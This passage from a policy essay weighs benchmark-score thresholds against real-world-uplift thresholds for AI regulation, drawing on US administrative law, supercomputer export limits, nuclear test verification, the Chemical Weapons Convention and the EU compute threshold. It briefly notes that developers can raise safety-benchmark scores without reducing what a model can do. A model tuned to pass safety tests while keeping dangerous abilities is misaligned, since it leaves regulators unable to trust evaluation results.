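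*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over a federal statute that covered "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. A court upheld the department's definition because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today a court would probably compare the two definitions and choose the one that better fits the statute.

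"Meaningful uplift" is at least as open to argument as "small". Suppose an agency decides that a model gives meaningful uplift if it makes success 1.5 times as likely, and a company says the law means 3 times. Unless Congress had clearly left that choice to the agency, a judge with no training in biology would have to pick the better reading. The agency might also choose a cautious figure just to avoid a lawsuit.

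*Loper Bright* had much less effect on disputes about measurement. Courts still defer to agencies on facts and on policy choices that Congress has assigned to them. If Congress expressly directed an agency to choose the tests and passing scores, a company would have to show that the agency had acted unreasonably, for instance by ignoring evidence that an answer key was wrong. A test list that Congress has clearly authorized is therefore easier to defend in court than an agency's interpretation of a vague threshold.

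Very broad authority creates legal problems of its own. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Congress must also give some guidance on how to use the power. If Congress told the agency to choose tests that predict real help with biological weapons, the agency's authority would be stronger, but a company could argue in court that a particular test doesn't predict that help.

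An agency that discovers a leaked or faulty test may need to replace it quickly. If it has "good cause", it can skip the usual public comment period or the wait before a rule takes effect. The Commerce Department waived a 30-day wait for its chip export rule in October 2023. A company could challenge the waiver as well as the new test, so skipping these steps adds legal risk.

These rules apply when federal courts review federal agencies. A California court interpreting SB 53 would follow the state's own approach, and usually no court could decide a dispute between two countries unless they had agreed on one.

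### An invented dispute between two states

Suppose Norland and Sudland have signed a treaty that bars the public release of any model above a trigger until its developer adds certain safeguards. A company in Sudland releases a model without these safeguards. Norland says the model is above the trigger, Sudland denies it, and the case goes to a tribunal under the treaty.

Suppose first that the trigger is a score of 60% on a named test. Norland ran the test once and got 62%. If repeated runs typically vary by 2.5 points, the 95% interval goes from about 57% to 67%. Norland can't prove that the model is above 60%, and Sudland can't prove that it is below, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. The same is true of any single result between about 55% and 65%. But the tribunal can order 25 runs and take the average, which reduces the typical error to half a point and the uncertain range to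 59–61%.

Suppose the trigger is meaningful uplift to novices trying to make a biological weapon. Norland ran a trial on a harmless substitute task, with 100 people in each group. Ten succeeded without the model and 19 with it, a ratio of 1.9 with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 3.9. Neither side can prove its case whether "meaningful" means 1.5, 2 or 3 times, because the interval includes all three. Making the estimate about twice as precise would take about four times as many people.

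The tribunal would also have to interpret the treaty before it could use the trial. Sudland says that Norland's volunteers had studied too much biology to be novices. It adds that a free model from a third country gives the same help, so there is no uplift. Norland replies that the baseline is a world without AI. If the treaty defines neither the novice nor the baseline, the tribunal has to define them itself, which could decide the case.

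In international courts, the state that asserts a fact normally has to prove it. The International Court of Justice kept to this rule in *Pulp Mills* (2010), even though Argentina argued that a precautionary approach should shift the burden to Uruguay. So unless the treaty provided otherwise, Norland would probably carry the burden under both triggers and lose on the evidence it has so far. It could afford more benchmark runs to support a finding under the score trigger, but under the real-world threshold the model might be on the market for a year or more before a larger trial produced a result.

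A treaty could instead put the burden of proof on Sudland, which has better access to the model and its records. Sudland could manage this for a score trigger. For a real-world threshold, it would have to prove that the model does not give novices meaningful help, which companies already find difficult with their own leading models.

The two triggers also differ in what counts as evidence. International courts admit almost anything and then decide how much weight it deserves, but under a score trigger little is relevant beyond the results of the named test and the records of how each side ran it. An email in which the company's scientists called the model dangerous would not matter. Under a real-world threshold, the tribunal could consider that email along with expert testimony, proxy tests and reports of misuse.

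Much of this wider evidence would be in Sudland, where Norland could not serve a subpoena. California has had trouble getting similar evidence from a company within its own borders, even after serving one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the Attorney General's office said it did not know the full scope of OpenAI's incidents because the company had not answered its "detailed questions". OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively and would continue to share information (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

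International law partly addresses this problem. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, where Britain could not investigate freely. The International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely more heavily on inference and circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the area. Norland could make the same argument about a model that runs only on servers in Sudland.

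Suppose Norland's best evidence is an intercepted message in which a terrorist group describes how the model helped the group past a difficult step. Publishing the message would reveal how Norland obtained it. Under the score trigger, Norland doesn't need the message. Secrecy is a problem there only if the test questions are secret, because Sudland then has to accept a score on questions it has never seen.

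Under the real-world threshold, Norland could probably withhold the message without penalty. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to hand over naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court did not hold the refusal against it. But Norland could not then use the message as evidence. If it showed the message to the judges in private, Sudland could not challenge it, and the judges would struggle to tell a real message from a forged one.

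Norland would do better to keep the message secret and use it to choose a harmless test task. Sudland could then repeat the test and dispute the result openly.

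## What do older treaties and export rules show?

Governments have had real disputes much like the one between Norland and Sudland. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking a limit on nuclear tests, while American scientists still disagreed about how to interpret the measurements. Officials who restricted supercomputer exports and diplomats who banned chemical weapons also had to choose whether to base their rules on something easy to check or on a description of the danger.

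### A speed limit for computers

The United States and Japan made most of the world's supercomputers in the 1980s. They restricted exports because the machines could help a buyer design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. By the early 1990s, the United States rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from its design, and required an export licence for any machine above a set limit. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, and the later figures below are for countries such as China, Russia and India.

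| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| February 2000 | 12,500 for military buyers, 20,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |
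| March 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops, up from 29 |

Histories disagree about the second figure. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) gives 2,000 MTOPS, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives the American limit as 1,500 MTOPS. It also reports that Japan protested that the Americans had acted alone, and refused to go above 1,500 itself.

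The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in about eight years, according to *Export Controls* (2002) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. That is equivalent to doubling about every ten months.

### Why the limit kept rising

In a 1999 report, the President justified raising the limit by saying that the newly freed computers were too widely available to control. He accepted that they had important military uses. Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, told a Senate committee that engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. By then, military buyers in Russia and China could import such machines without a licence.

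In *High Performance Computers* (2002), the Commerce Department made it a general principle to set the export limit just above what a risky buyer could already get from non-American sources. The limit therefore came to measure what the government could still control rather than what was dangerous, much as an uplift threshold does when its baseline includes last year's models.

There was a good practical reason to change the 1996 limits. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the old limits, an American company would have needed a licence to sell such a computer to the Russian army, and to sell many models to a Russian bank.

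Officials had to rely on forecasts to raise the limit in time, and some were wrong. The President justified the 2002 increase by predicting that ten named companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. When GAO asked the companies that spring, only Unisys was making such a server. The United States had also raised its limit without the agreement of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary group of countries that coordinates these controls. The group adopted the same figure in December 2002, and the United States brought its main control list into line a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update*, 2003).

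Buyers could also get around the limit by linking many small computers together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes clusters of readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of August 2000. It includes a picture of a cluster at a research centre in India. A cluster was harder to run than a single large machine, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that it was not an equal substitute. But the rule covered individual machines, so a country could assemble a powerful system without importing anything that needed a licence.

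Exporters and officials rarely had to argue about a machine's rating, since they could calculate it from the specifications. Checking how the buyer used the machine was much harder. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the licence rules, and a Chinese military institute acquired a Sun computer through a distributor in Hong Kong. Johnson testified that the usual inspections after delivery could confirm where a computer was but not what it was used for.

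### Replacing the measure

By 2006 the measure, MTOPS, was out of date, as was the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS included operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had become very good at, so it overstated their usefulness for scientific work by up to a factor of two. MTOPS also didn't distinguish ordinary processors from vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were better suited to some military problems.

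The replacement counts only operations on long, precise numbers and gives vector processors three times the weight:

Rating = 0.9 × vector speed + 0.3 × other speed

The new limit was a weighted speed of 0.75 trillion operations per second. A vector machine reached it at an unweighted speed of about 0.83 trillion, and an ordinary machine at 2.5 trillion. The new measure was still calculated from a machine's design, but the Bureau based the weights on how the two types performed in tests on a range of real applications.

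Even with a better measure, officials still had to choose where to set the limit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the agencies could not document why they had chosen 0.75 over the alternatives. Of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a licence. The Defense Department replied that nobody could realistically analyse every military use of every computer in the range. That is a fair point, but it means officials couldn't show how the limit related to the danger.

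The new measure has lasted longer than the old one, although its limit has kept changing. In 2023 the Bureau raised the limit from 29 to 70 because large business servers were approaching 29, and it expected the change to last "a few years" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions*, 2023). The formula suits AI less well, because AI models do most of their arithmetic with the short numbers that officials stopped counting in 2006. The United States used a different measure when it restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022.

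### A limit on nuclear tests

The limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty never changed. The treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, banned underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither country ratified it until 1990, but both said they had kept to the limit since 1976.

To enforce the limit, each side had to estimate yields from thousands of kilometres away. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* divides the job into detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion and estimating its yield. At 150 kilotons the first two were easy, but yield estimates were long disputed.

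An explosion sends waves through the Earth, and seismologists convert the height of the waves at distant stations into a magnitude. Each whole unit of magnitude means waves ten times as high. They then find the yield with a formula of this form:

Magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constants a and b depend on the test site. Under Nevada, where the Americans tested, hot and partly molten rock absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site at Shagan River, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that lets more of it through. The same bomb therefore looks bigger in Kazakhstan. Published work by the seismologist John Murphy gives these constants:

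| Site | a | b | Yield for a magnitude of 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | (6.0 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.57, so about 370 kilotons |
| Shagan River | 4.45 | 0.75 | (6.0 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.07, so about 117 kilotons |

An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test with a magnitude of 6.0 would report a yield more than twice the limit, even though the actual yield was well below it. Even with the right formula, small errors matter because the magnitude scale is logarithmic. A magnitude of 6.1 at Shagan River implies about 158 kilotons, so an error of 0.1 could make a legal test look like a violation.

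### Accusations of cheating

American officials knew about the difference between the sites and argued over how much to correct for it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) complained that the Carter administration's 1977 correction brought apparent yields of around 300 kilotons into compliance. The think tank saw this as a way to avoid confronting Moscow. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit.

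Many scientists agreed with the correction and thought it should be larger. In 1987 Evernden and Marsh argued that ignoring geological differences had led to inflated yield estimates and incorrect claims of cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress, reviewed statistical studies of the Soviet tests and found the pattern consistent with Soviet compliance with the limit.

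Officials often described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. If 95% of estimates fall between half and twice the true yield, a 300-kiloton test has only about a 2.5% chance of producing an estimate below the 150-kiloton limit. A country that repeatedly tested at 300 kilotons would almost certainly be caught, although "a factor of two" makes it sound as though the Soviet Union could have done so unnoticed. Tests at exactly 150 kilotons would appear to break the limit half the time. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty and then treated it as a fatal flaw in seismic monitoring, because they wanted testing to continue.

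The negotiators had foreseen some of this, and the two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The treaty's original protocol also required the two sides to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests, so that both could work out the right constants. But this exchange depended on ratification. The United States held off ratifying partly because it doubted the measurements, and so it didn't get the data that would have improved them.

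### Measuring the same explosion

The American and Soviet governments began new talks in November 1987 and agreed to measure two explosions together. In this Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists went to Nevada for the explosion on 17 August 1988, and American scientists went to the Soviet test site at Shagan River for the one on 14 September.

Besides using seismometers, the teams measured the explosions at close range. The American method, CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spreads through the rock, it crushes and shortens the cable, and scientists calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The method depends much less than remote seismology does on the rock thousands of kilometres away. *Test ban compliance* describes it as the alternative that critics of remote seismology had seized upon.

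The joint measurements also gave each side an explosion of known size at the other's site, which seismologists could use to check their constants. So the experiment improved the distant method as well as showing that the close one worked.

A new protocol followed in June 1990. It let each side measure the yield of the other's tests planned above 50 kilotons, either on site or with seismic stations inside the testing country. For tests planned above 35 kilotons, inspectors could examine the rock and the hole. The treaty entered into force that December, but the Soviet Union had held its last test in October, so the Americans never measured a Soviet explosion under the new rules.

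The limit lasted because a kiloton meant the same thing in 1990 as in 1974. The governments spent most of those years disputing how to convert what they could observe into what they couldn't, and they made progress once they measured the same event and shared the data. A proxy test for AI needs a similar conversion, from a score to the amount of real-world help a model provides, and two models with the same score may provide different amounts.

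### A ban by purpose, with lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bases its central ban on purpose rather than on a number. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

The convention also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and contains chemicals with little use except as weapons. Companies and inspectors use the lists to know what to look for, but under the convention's text the lists do not define chemical weapons, so a state can't escape the ban by inventing a chemical that isn't listed.

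In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Novichok agents were on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. Independent laboratories tested samples for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, and confirmed Britain's identification of the agent.

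Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed additions to Schedule 1, and Russia made its own proposal. In November 2019 the member states approved both sets of changes by consensus, the first time they had amended the lists. The amendments took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. The ban had applied throughout, but until then states did not have to declare the newly listed agents or accept Schedule 1 inspections of them.

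The general ban also covers common chemicals that would be impractical to list. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because water companies and factories use it every day, but using it to hurt people violates the convention. OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in 2018. Syria and Russia rejected the finding.

Inspectors can confirm a chemical's identity and compare the amount at a factory with the amount the state declared. In July 2023 they verified the destruction of the last declared stockpile. They have more trouble finding undeclared stocks and establishing who used a weapon and why. Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury poisoning, Russia denied involvement, and the laboratory results could not settle who was responsible.

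States have also disagreed about what counts as a permitted purpose. The convention allows some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and for years governments argued over whether that included spraying powerful drugs that act on the brain. In 2021 the members voted that it did not, with Russia among those opposed. The broad wording had lasted, but settling one of its main ambiguities took more than two decades.

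### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nuclear explosion has one yield, so if two competent teams get different answers, at least one is wrong, and better instruments should bring them closer together. But a model can have several correct scores on the same benchmark, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, and sharing data would not settle which score a law should use.

Calibration also stays valid longer for a nuclear test site than for AI models. Once seismologists had good constants for Shagan River, they could apply them to every nuclear test there, past and future. If researchers found that a score of 70% on a biology benchmark meant a model doubled a novice's chance of success, the next model might reach 70% through different abilities and help novices less.

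AI testing also has no equivalent yet of CORRTEX, the cable buried beside a bomb to measure its yield. The US government considered CORRTEX accurate to within about 30% for large tests. The closest equivalent for biological uplift is a laboratory trial like Hong's, whose estimate was far less precise. If American and Chinese institutes tested the same model together, they would learn more about how their methods differ than about how dangerous the model is.

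The comparison with chemicals is weaker for a different reason. A sample has the same composition in every laboratory, so inspectors can test for a chemical once it is on a list. A developer can change a model's abilities with a little extra training, as can a user with better software, and no laboratory test of the model file would show what it can now do.

The general ban also depends on purpose, whereas real-world thresholds for AI depend on ability. Someone who stores a large quantity of nerve agent will struggle to give an innocent explanation. A company with a model that can explain virology can give many, since the same model helps students, doctors and vaccine researchers. A law that covered only models their developers intended for weapons would miss nearly all the models that worry governments. AI rules can still borrow the relation between the ban and the lists, in which leaving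 a weapon off the lists delays inspections but doesn't make it legal.

Supercomputers are the closest of the three to AI, because they are general-purpose machines whose performance improves quickly. Their limit resembles today's computing-power triggers more than a score trigger, since an exporter could calculate a machine's rating before building it. Clusters are also a warning for AI, where a user may combine several models that are each below a threshold. But supercomputers were large objects that only a few companies made and buyers could not copy. When investigators found the Sun computer in China, its new owners sent it back to the United States, whereas nobody can take back a model's weights in the same way once they are released.

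## Can the two triggers be combined?

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad ban with lists that its members can amend. AI rules could similarly combine a real-world threshold with a benchmark score. At least four designs exist, and they differ mainly in how they use the score. It can be a condition that an agency sets, a screen before closer testing, a presumption that the developer may rebut, or one part of a trigger that combines two kinds of test.

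### Four ways to join them

In the simplest design, the legislature describes the danger in words and an agency turns the words into technical conditions. Executive Order 14110 worked this way, and the final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency update its thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, quotes the limits on these updates: any new threshold had to reflect technological developments and scientific literature, and apply to models that pose a significant risk of critical harm. The second limit ties the number to the description, so a court could ask whether the number still identifies dangerous models. The order and the bill both based their thresholds on computing power, but an agency could set a benchmark score in the same way.

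A benchmark score can also be used only to decide which models get closer testing. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a computing threshold should be this kind of filter, and Bommasani and colleagues agree that it may work best as an easy first check. A regulator could estimate a model's computing power before training, run a quick set of benchmarks after training, and keep uplift trials for the models that score highest.

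Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 combines the two triggers. Microsoft uses benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, as "leading indicators" of dangerous abilities. A model that scores high enough gets a deeper assessment for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. The published framework does not appear to give the score that triggers this assessment.

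A Chinese framework published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI sets a yellow line for each risk as an early warning and a red line to mark intolerable risk. The yellow line is only partly a screen, because a model that crosses it immediately needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The laboratory's first round of tests found no model past a red line. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were past the yellow line, and it said that stronger claims would need deeper assessment. The American companies' proxy tests had the same problem.

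Under a rebuttable presumption, a high score would trigger the duties at once, and the developer could then try to show that its model is not dangerous. This differs from a screen, which normally leaves a model unregulated until somebody shows that it is dangerous. The EU bases a presumption of this kind on computing power, but no government seems to base one on a benchmark score.

The fourth design is the "dual-trigger" framework proposed in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another external study for the Joint Research Centre. It combines benchmarks of general capability with safety benchmarks, which test for harmful tendencies such as deceiving people or helping with an attack. The argument for using both is that a highly capable model isn't necessarily dangerous, and a less capable one may be.

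It is unclear whether a model must meet both criteria or only one. Vanschoren recommends classifying models on "a combination" of the two, which suggests both. But Vanschoren also wants to catch models that are not among the strongest yet have dangerous tendencies, which is possible only if failing the safety tests is enough by itself. Suppose that of 20 models, 6 are highly capable, 5 fail the safety tests, and 3 of these do both. A law that requires both results would cover 3 models, while one that requires either would cover 8.

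To save money, Vanschoren would run the expensive safety tests only on models that reach a minimum capability score or are meant for sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis. Every model would first go through the general benchmarks and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. A weaker model with dangerous knowledge of biology, the kind of model safety benchmarks are supposed to find, could pass those quick tests and never be tested on biology.

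A more basic difficulty is that both tests in this design produce scores. A safety benchmark measures how a model behaves in a test, not what people can do with it. As with xAI's limits, a developer can improve the result without making the model less capable. Vanschoren accepts that a simple numerical score can't fully describe risk, and recommends adding red-teaming, in which human experts look for weaknesses. That would bring the design closer to a screen followed by expert judgement than to a combination of two scores.

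### What a screen catches and misses

Suppose a regulator has 20 models to screen. Four are past a real-world threshold for biological weapons, but nobody knows which. The screening test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 30% of the rest. On average, it flags 3.6 of the 4 dangerous models and 4.8 of the 16 harmless ones, or about 8 in total. If only flagged models go on to an expensive trial, the regulator avoids nearly 12 trials and misses 0.4 dangerous models on average.

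If the test's errors are independent, an average of 0.4 misses among the four means about a 34% chance of missing at least one.

The regulator can miss fewer by lowering the score that leads to closer testing. The rates in this table are also invented.

| Score line | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models cleared | Models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
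| 45 | 99% | 31% | 15.0 | 0.04 | 11.0 |
| 50 | 96% | 50% | 11.8 | 0.16 | 8.0 |
| 55 | 90% | 70% | 8.4 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 60 | 79% | 84% | 5.7 | 0.84 | 2.6 |
| 65 | 62% | 93% | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Moving the line from 55 to 50 catches another 0.24 dangerous models on average and adds 3.2 needless reviews, or about 13 for each extra dangerous model caught. Moving it again to 45 adds about 25 for each one. If a missed model could lead to an epidemic, even the second move may be justified. But if each review is an eight-week laboratory trial, a government may not have the laboratories for 15 of them.

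The closer test makes mistakes too. If it finds 80% of the dangerous models that reach it, the two stages together find 72%, or about 2.9 of the 4. The closer test would have found 3.2 if the regulator had given it to every model. Using a screen therefore always means missing more dangerous models, and the reason to use one is that the regulator cannot fully test every model.

A screen also saves less work as models improve. If 16 of the 20 models were past the threshold, the test with a cutoff of 55 would flag 15.6 models on average and miss 1.6 of the 16. The regulator would still have to run most of the trials, so it could reasonably drop the screen and apply the duties to every model.

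In practice, the regulator would have to estimate a figure like 90% itself. It would learn more by running the screen on models that a full test had already found dangerous, if there were any, than by giving the full test to a few models that the screen had cleared. In the original example, only about 1 cleared model in 29 is dangerous, so a few spot checks would probably find nothing.

All this assumes that developers don't train their models to get a particular score. It also matters who runs the screen. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York as evidence that a rule can fail when companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, because many conclude that it doesn't.

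### When the easy test becomes the whole rule

The main weakness of a combined rule is that officials may use only the part that is easy to apply, and then fail to keep it up to date. The best available example is the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, which is supposed to keep up with the most advanced models. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the European Commission has a statutory duty to update the thresholds "when necessary". The duty has no deadline, and the Commission largely decides when an update is necessary.

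Governments began asking for an update to the threshold before the rules applied. France wanted one by 2 August 2025, according to a document described in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). That July, the Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

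LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the computing threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026), citing an internal document, reports that the Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk. The Commission would use those criteria to look beyond computing power to what a model can do. LexisNexis cautions that the Commission may still act on lower-priority items in 2026.

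By April the Commission had still not committed to changing the figure, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but the duties for general-purpose models continued as planned, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

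The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In November, its AI Office briefed an advisory forum on enforcement and recent developments in AI capabilities (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted an act that changes the figure.

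The delay causes errors in both directions. The presumption covers more and more models that pass 10²⁵ operations but are no longer near the frontier. Other models stay below the threshold but perform as well as models above it. Pistillo and colleagues report that improvements made after training, such as better prompting and tools, can be worth 5 to 30 times as much training. With the smallest of those gains, a model trained with 2×10²⁴ operations could match one trained with 10²⁵. Raising the threshold would fix the first error but worsen the second. The think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the Act for relying on a one-dimensional threshold, and the criticism seems right here because no single computing figure would separate these models correctly.

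There are some good reasons to be cautious about changing the computing figure. Companies plan large training runs around it, and a change could upset those plans. The Commission also has limited staff for testing models, which takes far more work than counting operations. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has defended the Act's ability to keep up with developments and pointed to advice from a panel of 60 experts (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The Commission can designate a model without changing the figure, but if it rarely does so, the figure will in effect be the rule.

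### Who can change the number

The EU would change its figure through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the Commission can adopt without a new law. Other legal systems have their own procedures for technical updates.

| Procedure | Who makes the change | Who can stop or delay it | Time after a formal proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | The Commission | Parliament or the Council of member states | Three months for objections, or up to six, after adoption |
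| Ordinary US agency rule | The agency | Courts, or Congress through a new law | Several months to several years |
| US interim final rule | The agency, with authority from Congress or good cause | The same | It can take effect almost at once, with comments afterwards |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, technical change to an annex | The member states | One objection sends the change to a full conference | Up to about 14 months if nobody objects |
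| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | The member states | A large enough minority of members | Six months after members receive formal notice |

In principle, the delegated act is one of the faster procedures, and it takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Yet the EU's figure has not changed, because only the Commission can start the process. A legislature worried about stalled updates should therefore consider who has to act first as well as who has a veto.

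Regulators seem more likely to review their rules when the law sets a deadline. Pistillo and colleagues cite a study that found this among American agencies when the law set a clear interval. EU lawmakers can set deadlines too. Their July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts on overlaps with product-safety law by 2 August 2027, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The computing threshold has no such deadline. Vanschoren would extend the six-monthly review of capability benchmarks to safety benchmarks.

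A law could go further and say what happens if the agency misses the date. For instance, if nobody had renewed a score for a year, it might no longer be used to clear models, and every model would go on to closer testing. Developers would then have a reason to press for an update instead of benefiting from an outdated test. But a busy or badly funded agency could impose heavy costs on the whole industry by doing nothing.

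It also matters whether officials can change the measure or only the number. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten the timetable for gases it already controls without a new round of ratification, but adding a new group of gases takes a full amendment. Members agreed on one for hydrofluorocarbons in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019. Under an AI treaty with similar rules, members could raise a passing score within months but might need years to replace a leaked benchmark. The European Commission can change the computing figure and add benchmarks and indicators, but it is less clear that a delegated act could base the presumption on a benchmark score instead.

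### Does combining them only hide the choice?

A sceptic might say that drafters combine the two triggers because they can't decide between them. The triggers will sometimes give different results, and someone will then have to choose between them, probably under pressure and without guidance from the law.

A model might have a high benchmark score even though good evidence shows that it gives novices no real help in making a weapon. Another might have a low score even though novices have used it to get much closer to making one.

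| Design | High score, little real help | Low score, serious help |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions set by an agency | Covered until the agency changes the conditions | Not covered until the agency changes the conditions |
| Screen before closer testing | Closer testing clears it | Missed, unless the regulator can order a test anyway |
| Rebuttable presumption | Covered until the developer proves its case | Not covered, unless the regulator can designate it |
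| Dual trigger | Depends on whether one test is enough | Depends on whether the safety tests detect the danger and are enough alone |

The objection is strongest against the dual trigger as Vanschoren describes it, because it is still undecided whether both triggers must be met or only one. It also applies to conditions set by an agency, because if the agency never revises them, the score alone determines every case and the description of the danger has no effect except to make the law sound better.

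The objection is much weaker against a screen or a presumption. Those designs do make the choice, but separately for each kind of error. In a screen, regulators use real-world evidence to decide what happens to a model with a high score, but exempt a model with a low score on the basis of the score alone. This can be sensible if the threshold is low enough that few dangerous models fall below it. In a presumption, the score determines who has to produce the evidence, and regulators decide the rest based on that evidence.

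To catch models that score low but give serious help, the law could let the regulator order closer testing of any model, whatever its score, when there is credible evidence of danger, such as a report of misuse or a warning from independent scientists. The EU's power to designate models works roughly like this. The law would have to say how much evidence is enough, and it would have to require less than proof of meaningful uplift, since the closer testing is meant to find out whether there is any.
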